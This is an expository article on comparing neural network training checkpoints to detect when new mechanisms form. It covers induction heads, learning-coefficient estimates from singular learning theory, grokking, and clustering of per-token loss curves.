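# Comparing training checkpoints to detect new mechanisms in neural networks

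## What does comparing checkpoints mean, and what counts as a new mechanism?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps, and developers usually save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy is called a checkpoint. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out when a network acquired some ability and which part of it changed at that point. They need earlier checkpoints because the final weights don't record how the network developed. A finished network may contain a component that copies repeated phrases, for example, but researchers can't tell from its weights whether that component appeared early or late, suddenly or gradually.

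Some methods track the network's errors on single words across checkpoints, and others compare its internal activity or outputs from one checkpoint to the next. An alternative approach from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, estimates the learning coefficient, which measures roughly how much the weights can change without making the predictions worse.

### What there is to compare

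Most of this research concerns language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each training step, the training program runs the network on a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions were, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Weights are the numbers the network stores, and they stay the same whatever text it reads. Activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from those weights for a particular text. The network's final outputs are the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which a standard formula turns into probabilities.

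The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one twentieth gives a loss of 3.0 nats. Developers usually watch the average loss over many tokens. Per-token loss is the loss on a single token in a specific context.

A researcher can compare two checkpoints by their weights, activations, outputs or losses, and the results can disagree. Comparing weights is the most direct because it requires no text, but weights also change when little else does. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, late in training, between steps 120,000 and 130,000.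 The squared distance between weight settings grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps elapsed, as it does for a particle in random motion. They represented outputs by the log-probabilities that the models gave to 10,000 fixed texts, and the squared distance between these grew only with about the 0.2 power of elapsed steps. Ten times as many steps thus meant about ten times the squared distance in weights but about 1.6 times in outputs. Kishino and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. A large change in weights is therefore poor evidence of a new mechanism.

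If both checkpoints read the same text, their activations show how each one arranges its inputs internally. Some differences in activations are also meaningless. Rotating all the activations in a layer changes every number but preserves all distances and angles between inputs, so anyone comparing activations must first decide which transformations to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that two networks with different outputs must have different activations in some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference, but that networks with matching outputs can still differ internally. Comparing outputs can therefore miss a mechanism that is still incomplete, or one that has replaced another with the same function. Losses contain even less information than outputs because they depend only on the probability of the correct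 token. If a network moves probability from one wrong token to another, its loss stays the same.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A mechanism is a part of the network's internal computation that does an identifiable job and whose removal changes behaviour in a predictable way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses the word more loosely, for any organisation of activations and operations that together produce a behaviour. We include the condition about removal because it is a test that a candidate mechanism can fail.

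A transition is a short stretch of training in which a measured quantity changes much faster than before or after. Another quantity measured on the same checkpoints may show no transition. Grokking is the best-known example. A network trained on modular arithmetic first memorises its training examples, and its accuracy on new ones stays near chance for a long time before it rises sharply. As Barez and colleagues recount, the circuit that solves the problem in general grows gradually while that accuracy is still flat, and accuracy jumps once the circuit dominates and the memorising parts disappear.

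It helps to distinguish three claims: that something changed, that a mechanism formed, and that the mechanism is of a particular kind, such as a search over possible actions. A transition in any reliable measurement supports the first claim. To show that a mechanism formed, researchers have to locate the part responsible and intervene on it, usually by ablation, which means switching the part off and observing what the network can no longer do. Barez and colleagues call a part necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network neutralised. In practice, a candidate is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour.

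Claims about what kind of mechanism a network has require more evidence. To show that a network plans, for example, researchers must establish that it represents future actions and that those representations affect what it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides such evidence for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers used probes to find where the agent represented its own future moves and those of the boxes. Probes are small classifiers trained on activations to test whether they encode a chosen property. The researchers then wrote alternative plans into the activations. When they did this at the third layer, the agent followed the new plan in 98.8 percent of interventions on its own route and 80.6 percent of those on a box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent when they used randomly initialised probes. The plan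 representations emerged during training at the same time as planning-like behaviour, which links the mechanism to a particular period of training.

### Induction heads, the standard known event

Researchers usually test methods for detecting new mechanisms on the formation of induction heads, a type of attention head. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that contain attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights.

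In the sequence A B C A B, the letters stand for arbitrary tokens and the right continuation is C. At every position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the position just before and records which token is there. The position of C therefore carries the record "preceded by B". In a later layer, the induction head at the final B compares the current token with these records, finds the match at C, attends there and raises the logit of C. Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, the circuit ordinarily needs two layers. The rule doesn't depend on memorised phrases, since it works for any tokens, including random strings that never occurred in training.

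That property gives a clean test. The experimenter feeds the network a random string of n tokens twice in a row and measures how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed it in the first:

prefix-matching score of head h = (1/n) · Σ a_h(i, i − n + 1), summed over positions i = n + 1 to 2n,

where a_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from position i to position j. A head that always attends where induction requires scores 1.

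Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tied these heads to an abrupt improvement in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the context to predict better. They studied 34 transformers over training and measured this ability as the loss at the 500th token of a context minus the loss at the 50th. Up to about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the later token had an advantage of less than 0.15 nats. By 5 billion tokens the advantage had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for models of very different sizes. An advantage of 0.4 nats corresponds to about 1.5 times the probability on the correct token. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, as did a small bump in the average loss, the only place where the loss curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes, because the circuit needs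 more than one layer.

The evidence so far is that the two changes happen at the same time. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key, the vector heads match against to decide where to attend, with the key of the token before it. This builds the previous-token step into a single layer. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Ablating induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was weaker, because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations at full scale and only 15 points in time. They allowed that a common cause, such as the network learning to pass information between layers at all, might have produced both changes in these models.

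Induction heads form reliably enough during training for their formation to serve as a benchmark. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that batch size and context length alone predict how many training tokens it takes for the heads to form. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

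It is less clear what this event represents. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model and excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 percent of the total. At step 5,000 the model repeated random strings with 13.3 percent accuracy, against 93.7 percent for an ordinarily trained model, and the comparison of early and late tokens no longer showed a sudden jump. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random still reached 93.5 percent. The researchers also tested 34 tasks whose answers cannot be copied, such as naming Cairo after examples that pair other countries with their capitals. On these, the altered model finished at 19.5 percent accuracy, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model, and acquired the ability at a similar point in training. The main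 comparison used only one random seed, but it suggests that the jump marks a copying mechanism that other forms of in-context learning do not depend on.

A high prefix-matching score does not show that the network relies on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copied snippets into the training text of models with up to one billion parameters, keeping the computing budget fixed. Induction activity rose, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer caused the largest relative loss in models trained only on natural text. The snippets had produced more heads that showed the induction pattern, but the work was spread redundantly among them.

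A circuit can persist while the heads that make it up change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) screened every head in three models of the one-billion-parameter class at a series of checkpoints. The induction circuit, which copies from earlier text, was in place within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training. Of all the heads that belonged to it either then or at the end of training, only about a third belonged at both times, because some early heads faded and others joined late. Dating the model's ability to copy therefore does not date the particular heads that do the copying in the finished model. Xu also found a separate change in attention, in which heads come to fix on the first token regardless of content. In OLMo 1B, the share of such heads jumped from 7 to 70 percent between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after the induction circuit had formed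 at about 23 billion. A measurement that registered only that attention had reorganised would not distinguish these events.

### Why the average loss hides events

The induction bump is visible because repeated text is so common. Most mechanisms help with far fewer tokens, and a small calculation shows what becomes of them in the average. Suppose that a text contains 20 equal groups of tokens, each of which depends on one skill. The loss on every group falls from 4 nats to 2 along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and the groups differ only in when they fall: the midpoints lie at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 20,000. For group k,

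loss at step t = 2 + 2 / (1 + exp((t − 1,000k) / 400)).

The table sets the average over all 20 groups beside the tenth group alone.

| Step | Average loss (nats) | Loss on group 10 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.25 | 3.99 |
| 9,000 | 3.15 | 3.85 |
| 10,000 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| 11,000 | 2.95 | 2.15 |
| 12,000 | 2.85 | 2.01 |

Group 10's loss falls by 1.70 nats between steps 9,000 and 11,000, which is 85 percent of its total improvement. Its slope at step 10,000 is nearly forty times its slope at step 8,000. The average loss falls by 0.10 nats every thousand steps, and its slope stays within about 1.2 percent of that rate between steps 3,000 and 18,000, so the twenty transitions together look like a straight line. The average looks smooth because the transitions overlap. If the drops were four times as sharp, the average would become a visible staircase, but with ten times as many of those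 sharper drops in the same run, it would be smooth again.

A network's overall loss can fall smoothly even when it learns individual skills abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each requiring the parity of a different set of bits, with some subtasks much more frequent than others. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss declined smoothly. Natural language is messier, since many tokens draw on several skills at once, but Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted sigmoids to single-token losses in more than a hundred language-model training runs and recovered the shape of the average loss from those fits.

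Barez and colleagues call the average loss curve the crudest instrument available for detecting transitions. A transition that affects overall performance shows up as a local peak in the curve's derivative, but most transitions are too small to produce one. A derivative that stays flat throughout, as in the example above, is therefore no evidence that no transition occurred.

A score for one ability, such as the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens, reveals changes that are hidden in the average loss, but researchers must choose the ability in advance. Methods that split the loss by example and group examples with similar loss histories can find changes that no predefined score covers. Another approach fits a statistical model with a few hidden states to a set of training measurements and treats each switch between states as a candidate event.

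The opposite error is also possible, because a score can rise abruptly while the network improves steadily. If an answer has ten tokens and the network gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p climbs from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, p¹⁰ goes from 3 to 11 to 35 percent. Barez and colleagues accept that such effects explain some reported leaps in ability, but not all, since sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and in internal activations. They leave open which transitions in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

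A sharp transition can also have gradual causes. The same survey describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became induction-like and their sum produced the abrupt change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training samples that most encouraged them and found those samples spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95 percent of the samples in the window where the heads emerge.

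### Yardsticks for the methods

Sensitivity is the ability to detect changes that affect only a few tokens or components. The derivative of the average loss has poor sensitivity.

Timing is the gap between the signal and the step at which the mechanism starts working. The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely it can be measured. Pythia's developers saved the network at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. For OLMo, another open model family, Aoyama and colleagues reported that the first checkpoint was at 4 billion tokens and judged that it probably came after the induction heads had formed. Xu studied a version whose first checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens. Using a different threshold, Xu placed the heads' formation at 23 billion tokens, so the date depends partly on the criterion even for the best-studied mechanism.

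A false alarm is a signal of change where no new mechanism formed, and the late drift of Pythia's weights could easily produce one. Researchers can guard against false alarms with a control run, which is a training run or simulated trajectory known to lack the mechanism. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues were good controls because nothing that appears in them can come from the two-layer circuit.

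Methods also differ in how much prior knowledge they need. The prefix-matching score requires a full description of what induction heads do, so it can't be used to find a mechanism that nobody has thought of. The average loss needs no prior knowledge of any mechanism, but it doesn't show what has formed.

Comparing checkpoints requires storing them all and analyzing each one, so the total compute grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The analysis of each checkpoint can range from one pass over a fixed text to training a separate auxiliary network.

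## What does the learning coefficient measure, and how well does it mark new mechanisms?

The learning coefficient measures how degenerate a network's loss is, meaning how freely the weights can change while the loss stays the same or nearly the same. A network with a highly degenerate loss works without precise weights, so it is simple in that sense and has a low coefficient. Researchers can estimate the coefficient as a single number for each checkpoint without knowing what mechanism they are looking for. If a new mechanism requires more of the weights to take particular values, the coefficient should change when the mechanism forms.

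### Degeneracy in one dimension

The learning coefficient measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as we tolerate less excess loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its loss is lowest at w = 0, and we accept any weight whose loss is within ε of that minimum. If the loss is w², the acceptable weights run from −√ε to √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. When ε shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 for w² but only from 0.63 to 0.2 for w⁴. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0, because its range stays the same however small ε becomes.

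With many weights, the range becomes a volume. For small ε, this volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor for some losses, where λ is the learning coefficient. If a network has d weights and each affects the loss independently and quadratically, λ is d/2. Redundancy among the weights lowers λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss (u + v)² with two weights. Increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

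The more familiar measure of flatness is curvature, given by the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At w = 0 the second derivative of w⁴ is zero, as it is for a weight that does nothing. Curvature therefore can't distinguish a learning coefficient of 1/4 from one of 0, but volume can.

Singular learning theory connects the coefficient to sudden changes through Bayesian inference. Given n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

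n × (average loss) + λ × ln n.

Suppose that solution A has λ = 10 and solution B has λ = 20, but B's loss is lower by 0.01 nats. With 1,000 examples, the penalty for A's extra loss is 10 and the penalty for B's extra complexity is 69, so A has the lower total penalty. With 20,000 examples, the penalties are 200 and 99, so B has the lower total. The order reverses at about 9,100 examples, and the learner moves abruptly from the simpler solution to the more accurate and more complex one.

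Training by gradient steps is a different process, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence for the analogy in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They worked out which solutions a very small network can settle into and argued that the learning coefficients of these solutions determine the Bayesian transitions between them. Networks of the same kind also went through rapid transitions during ordinary training, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at each one.

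### Estimating it by sampling

No one can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimator that replaces the volume with an average loss:

estimate = n × β × (average loss of weights sampled near the checkpoint − the checkpoint's own loss).

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature, explained below. In a degenerate region, random displacements barely raise the loss, so the estimate is low.

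The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes small steps. Each step combines a move down the gradient of the loss, as in ordinary training, with random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint that grows with distance. The inverse temperature, β, sets the weight of the loss relative to the noise. If β is small, the noise dominates and the sampler reaches weights with a high loss, while a large β keeps it where the loss is low. The strength of the pull, γ, limits how far the sampler can move from the checkpoint. A single estimate takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so the method needs a lot of compute.

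The factor nβ removes the effect of temperature in simple cases. Without the pull, a sampler on the loss w² has an average loss of 1/(2nβ), which gives the correct estimate of 1/2. On w⁴ the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives the correct estimate of 1/4. The pull distorts these estimates. On w² with a pull of strength γ, the estimate becomes nβ / (2nβ + γ), so if γ equals 2nβ, the estimate is 1/4, the correct value for w⁴. Ji and colleagues give the general version for a quadratic loss with many weights. A direction contributes about 1/2 if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and almost nothing if its curvature is well below. So in practice the estimate counts the directions whose curvature is above a threshold set by the experimenter.

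Theory gives the exact learning coefficient for some simple networks, so estimates can be checked against it. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried the estimator on linear networks that pass 100 inputs through r hidden units. Their true coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². The fitted estimates were about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is 11 to 13 percent too low. Estimates for polynomials also fell below the expected value of half the degree. Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, which counts against Lakkapragada's suggestion that restricting the inputs to a narrow range lets different polynomials compute the same function. At degrees below 500, the number of data points, a likelier explanation is that high powers of a small number barely affect the output, so changing their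 weights altered the loss too little for the sampler to register.

### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never at one. The estimate can then be negative, which is meaningless for the exponent of a volume. Suppose the loss is w², the checkpoint is at w = 1, nβ is 10, and there is no pull toward the checkpoint. The sampler moves to the minimum at w = 0 and stays near it, where its average loss is 0.05. The checkpoint's own loss is 1, so the estimate is 10 × (0.05 − 1) = −9.5. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), an introduction to the method, warns that negative estimates occur when the sampler strays and finds weights with a much lower loss.

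The usual remedy is a stronger pull, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* to get stable estimates throughout training. But a stronger pull also raises the threshold and hides more of the shallow directions. Ji and colleagues found that standard settings let the sampler move each weight in the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the pull.

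The absolute value of an estimate therefore means little for a real language model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that they can't guarantee their estimates are accurate, but they expect components with higher estimates to have higher coefficients. For dating a new mechanism, the useful quantity is the change in the estimate over one training run with the settings held fixed.

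### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient at checkpoints throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve lightly and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The plateaus, at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, divided training into five stages. The researchers then used separate measurements to find out what the model had learned in each stage.

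| Steps | Estimate | What the network acquired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Rises | Predictions from the current token alone, within 0.3 nats of the best possible |
| 900 to 6,500 | Rises | Use of token positions; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads, whose scores keep rising in the next stage |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Rises | Induction heads and in-context learning |
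| After 17,000 | Rises | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

Training with other random seeds produced similar divisions. This is good evidence that the coefficient registers important changes, including the formation of induction heads. The method placed the boundaries without needing a description of induction heads.

However, the learning coefficient shows only roughly when new mechanisms form. A plateau marks a pause between periods of change, and the induction heads formed somewhere inside a stage that lasted 8,500 steps, half of all training up to that point. The circuit also began to develop in an earlier stage. Before step 6,500, the heads that would later form it had already begun to read from and write to the same directions in the network's activations, although neither the outputs nor the attention patterns yet showed measurable change.

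The coefficient also did not show what had formed, so Hoogland and colleagues still needed the prefix-matching score to identify the induction heads. They do not claim that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and they expect only large changes to produce plateaus. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the coefficient in general as largely retrospective, since researchers detect a transition after training and match it to a known event. No one has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

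### Falling coefficients and grokking

The previous-token heads became prominent while the estimated learning coefficient was falling, even though one might expect a new mechanism to make a network more complex, as in the example of solutions A and B. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain this, but they leave the cause open.

A longer fall occurred in a second network, of about 50,000 parameters, which learned to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its context. Its estimated learning coefficient fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same period, many of the weights that rescale activations before the output went to zero, so the output no longer depended on a large number of other weights. The network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so this fall accompanied a loss of generality. The direction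 of a change in the coefficient therefore doesn't show whether the network has gained something.

The formula for Bayesian preference does allow the coefficient to fall, because it favours the solution with the lower coefficient when two solutions have the same loss. Grokking fits this description, because the memorising network and the generalising one both predict the training examples almost perfectly. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023), an early study by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, estimated the coefficient for networks trained on addition modulo a prime p. The coefficient grew roughly with p² in networks that had memorised the examples, but only in proportion to p in networks that generalised.

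Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tested this during training, with 100 random seeds and p = 53. Training accuracy reached its maximum early. The estimate peaked, then fell as accuracy on unseen examples rose. Since the sampler used only training data, the estimate contained information that training loss and training accuracy did not.

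The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived do not by themselves explain the observed decline in the learning coefficient. For a network with K hidden units, they give a coefficient of at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2, nearly three times as much, for a generalising solution that uses all K units independently. By these formulas, the coefficient can drop below the memorising limit only if the generalising network uses fewer than about a third of its units independently. The paper allows for solutions that use fewer units, but its measured final coefficients still grew in proportion to K.

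Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. It followed the coefficient closely until grokking was over, then rose while the coefficient kept falling to a plateau. The trace, a simpler measure, would have been enough to detect the grokking transition. But in Hoogland and colleagues' regression network, statistics of the Hessian did not show the clear stage boundaries that the coefficient did.

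Lakkapragada asked whether the coefficient could also explain how long grokking takes, and hypothesised that the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy, the quantity that combines loss and coefficient in the formula above. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship had the predicted direction but explained little of the variation in waiting time. In a second experiment, with 60 small networks, even the direction depended on how Lakkapragada defined a transition. The 332 networks that never grokked in the first experiment could have served as controls, but Lakkapragada estimated coefficients only for the networks that grokked, so the experiment does not show how often the coefficient changes similarly when a network fails to generalise.

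### A stress test with a control

Bhavith Chandra's *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?* (2026) did include a regime without the transition of interest. It was posted on the forum LessWrong on 8 May 2026 and mentions a manuscript, but no public copy of the manuscript has turned up. The post had received no comments by late September 2026.

Chandra used a toy model of superposition, the kind of network that Chen and colleagues had studied. Superposition means storing more features, or properties of the input, than there are dimensions. The network has to compress its input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Chandra focused on a jump in the weight matrix's effective rank from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how many directions carry most of the variation in the matrix.

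Chandra trained 20 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Only about a quarter showed a clean plateau followed by a jump, and about one in five got permanently stuck in a poor solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the estimated learning coefficient was consistently higher at the jump's midpoint than at randomly chosen points in the same run. Someone who had trained only one network would probably have had no clean jump to test the coefficient on.

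The control varied the sparsity of the features, meaning how often each is absent from the input. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features, one for each dimension, and never transitions to superposition. The coefficient still drifted about three times as much over training as it did at the standard sparsity of 0.7, although without a transition it should have stayed relatively stable. Chandra concludes that drift mostly reflects general progress in training and does not track the formation of circuits.

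The result is a strong reason not to treat every large change in the coefficient as a new mechanism, but it is weaker as a measurement of false alarms. A network at sparsity 0.3 does not make the jump, but it still has to learn its two features from random weights. Changing the sparsity also changes the data and the loss, and the size of the estimate depends on both. A stricter control would compare runs that made the jump with runs on the same data that did not, and the 20 seeds seem to include both.

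Chandra also found that the features emerged early, at around step 700, while the rank jumped late. The coefficient rose when the rank jumped, so using it to date the features would have placed them too late.

### Restricting the coefficient to parts of a network

A single number for the whole network can't show which part changed, so Wang and colleagues introduced two refined versions. The weight-refined coefficient lets the sampler vary only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined coefficient replaces the training text with other text to measure how tightly that kind of data constrains the weights. The two refinements can be combined.

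They applied these measures to the same kind of two-layer language model and sorted its heads by function into previous-token heads, induction heads, current-token heads, which attend to the token they are at, and multigram heads. The multigram heads were all the rest, named because removing them mainly made the model worse at predicting multigrams, common groups of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent. The weight-refined curves of different heads started out alike and then separated. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low coefficients, and heads that had memorised more multigrams ended with higher ones.

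Two induction heads had nearly the same learning coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters.

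The refined coefficient also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that no one had described. They suspected that predicting complex multigrams requires heads in both layers to work together, and that this begins between steps 6,500 and 8,500, when the model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. To test this, they measured the coefficients on text whose statistics came from a one-layer model, which can capture only simple multigrams. During that stage, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall while those of the second-layer heads rose. They interpreted this as the first-layer heads shifting from simple multigrams to a joint role with the second layer, and other interpretability techniques supported this interpretation. This result supports the method better than matching a curve to induction heads does, because the measurement came before the description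 of the mechanism. But the researchers already had a specific hypothesis, and they needed other techniques to support it.

### A test against a known circuit at larger scale

Ji and colleagues tested the component-level approach on all 154 checkpoints of Pythia's one-billion-parameter model. They first identified a circuit that predicts closing brackets, using only interventions and no geometric measurements. It involves 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the other processing blocks, called MLPs). Some keep a record of which brackets are open, others determine which type must close next, and others turn this into a prediction. When the researchers removed the directions that carry the record, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60 percent.

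They then measured the loss around each component, keeping displacements small enough to preserve the model's predictions. Within that region the loss was almost purely quadratic. Fourth-order terms are what distinguish w⁴ from a weight with no effect, and the correction for them was a median of 0.03 percent of the estimate in the settings where they calculated it. The coefficient's theoretical advantage over curvature was therefore almost absent in this model.

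Changes in a component's total curvature from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in the effect of removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51 after adjustment for loss, weight size and training step. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's curvature with the median removal effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50.

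In this region, the coefficient's estimator amounts to a count of steep directions, and this count was more specific to individual components. Its changes correlated at 0.47 with changes in the removal effect for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside it. The correlation was weaker inside the circuit because its components grew more important along directions that the count already included. A direction well above the threshold contributes 1/2, and it still contributes 1/2 if it becomes ten times steeper. The coefficient can therefore miss a mechanism that is gaining strength without using new directions.

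Another failure occurred because the eight heads in the first layer do overlapping work, so removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals would suggest. Changes in the sum of their curvatures had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the individual effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

This result comes from one model and one artificial task, and the circuit accounts for a skill that the model has only partly learned. At the final checkpoint, the coefficient and the effect of removing a component ranked components similarly on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

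## What do the loss curves of single tokens show that the average hides?

Per-token losses show which predictions changed as well as when, because they give a number for every token of an evaluation text. The learning coefficient gives only one number per checkpoint, or one per component.

The average hides these changes partly because many transitions overlap and partly because badly predicted tokens contribute most of the loss. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. When a token's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.05 nats, its probability rises from 61 to 95 percent. A fall from 6 to 5.55 nats lowers the average by the same amount but raises the token's probability only from 0.25 to 0.39 percent.

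### Grouping tokens by the shape of their curves

The researcher chooses a fixed evaluation text, preferably one the network never trained on, and runs every checkpoint on it. The losses form a table with one row per token and one column per checkpoint. A word that occurs twice gets two rows, because predicting it in different contexts may take different skills. Each row is a loss curve, and a clustering algorithm groups the curves that lie close together.

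The distance between two curves depends on what the researcher compares. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, list three options: the loss itself, the change in loss since the previous checkpoint, and the absolute size of that change. The table shows the effect of this choice on four invented tokens at four checkpoints. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

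| Token | Losses | Distance from A by loss | By change in loss | By absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| D | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 0 |

Token B improves when A does and by the same amount, but A's raw loss curve is closer to that of C, which improves earlier. Clustering tokens by their change in loss groups A with B. Clustering by absolute change also adds D, which gets worse when A improves. This is useful if one mechanism helps some predictions and harms others, but it mixes opposite effects in one cluster.

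Another way to bring A and B together is to normalise each curve, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that only its shape remains. This also magnifies the noise in nearly flat curves, so it is best to remove them first.

Change in loss has its own drawbacks. Subtracting neighbouring checkpoints increases random noise by about 40 percent, and a drop spread over ten checkpoints becomes ten small changes. The measured distance between two sharp drops is also the same whether they occur one checkpoint apart or a hundred, because they don't overlap in either case.

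Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered their curves with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and leaves the rest unassigned. Each curve is treated as a point with one coordinate per checkpoint. *How HDBSCAN Works*, in the hdbscan documentation, explains that the algorithm first measures the distance from each point to its kth nearest neighbour, which is short in crowded regions and long in sparse ones. It uses this distance to push isolated points further from all others, so that a stray point can't connect two groups. It then links the points and removes the links from longest to shortest, which breaks the data into smaller and smaller groups. If fewer points than a set minimum split off, the algorithm counts them as points lost from the existing group, not as a new group. It keeps the groups that last longest as links are removed and labels all other points noise.

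With HDBSCAN, the researcher doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance, and unrelated tokens don't have to be put in a cluster. But it can miss small groups. For an English text of 12,600 tokens, Kangaslahti and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 300 and k to one fifteenth of the tokens, or 840 for the full set. If only 300 tokens shared a curve, the 840th neighbour of each would lie outside the group, so HDBSCAN would not treat the group as dense.

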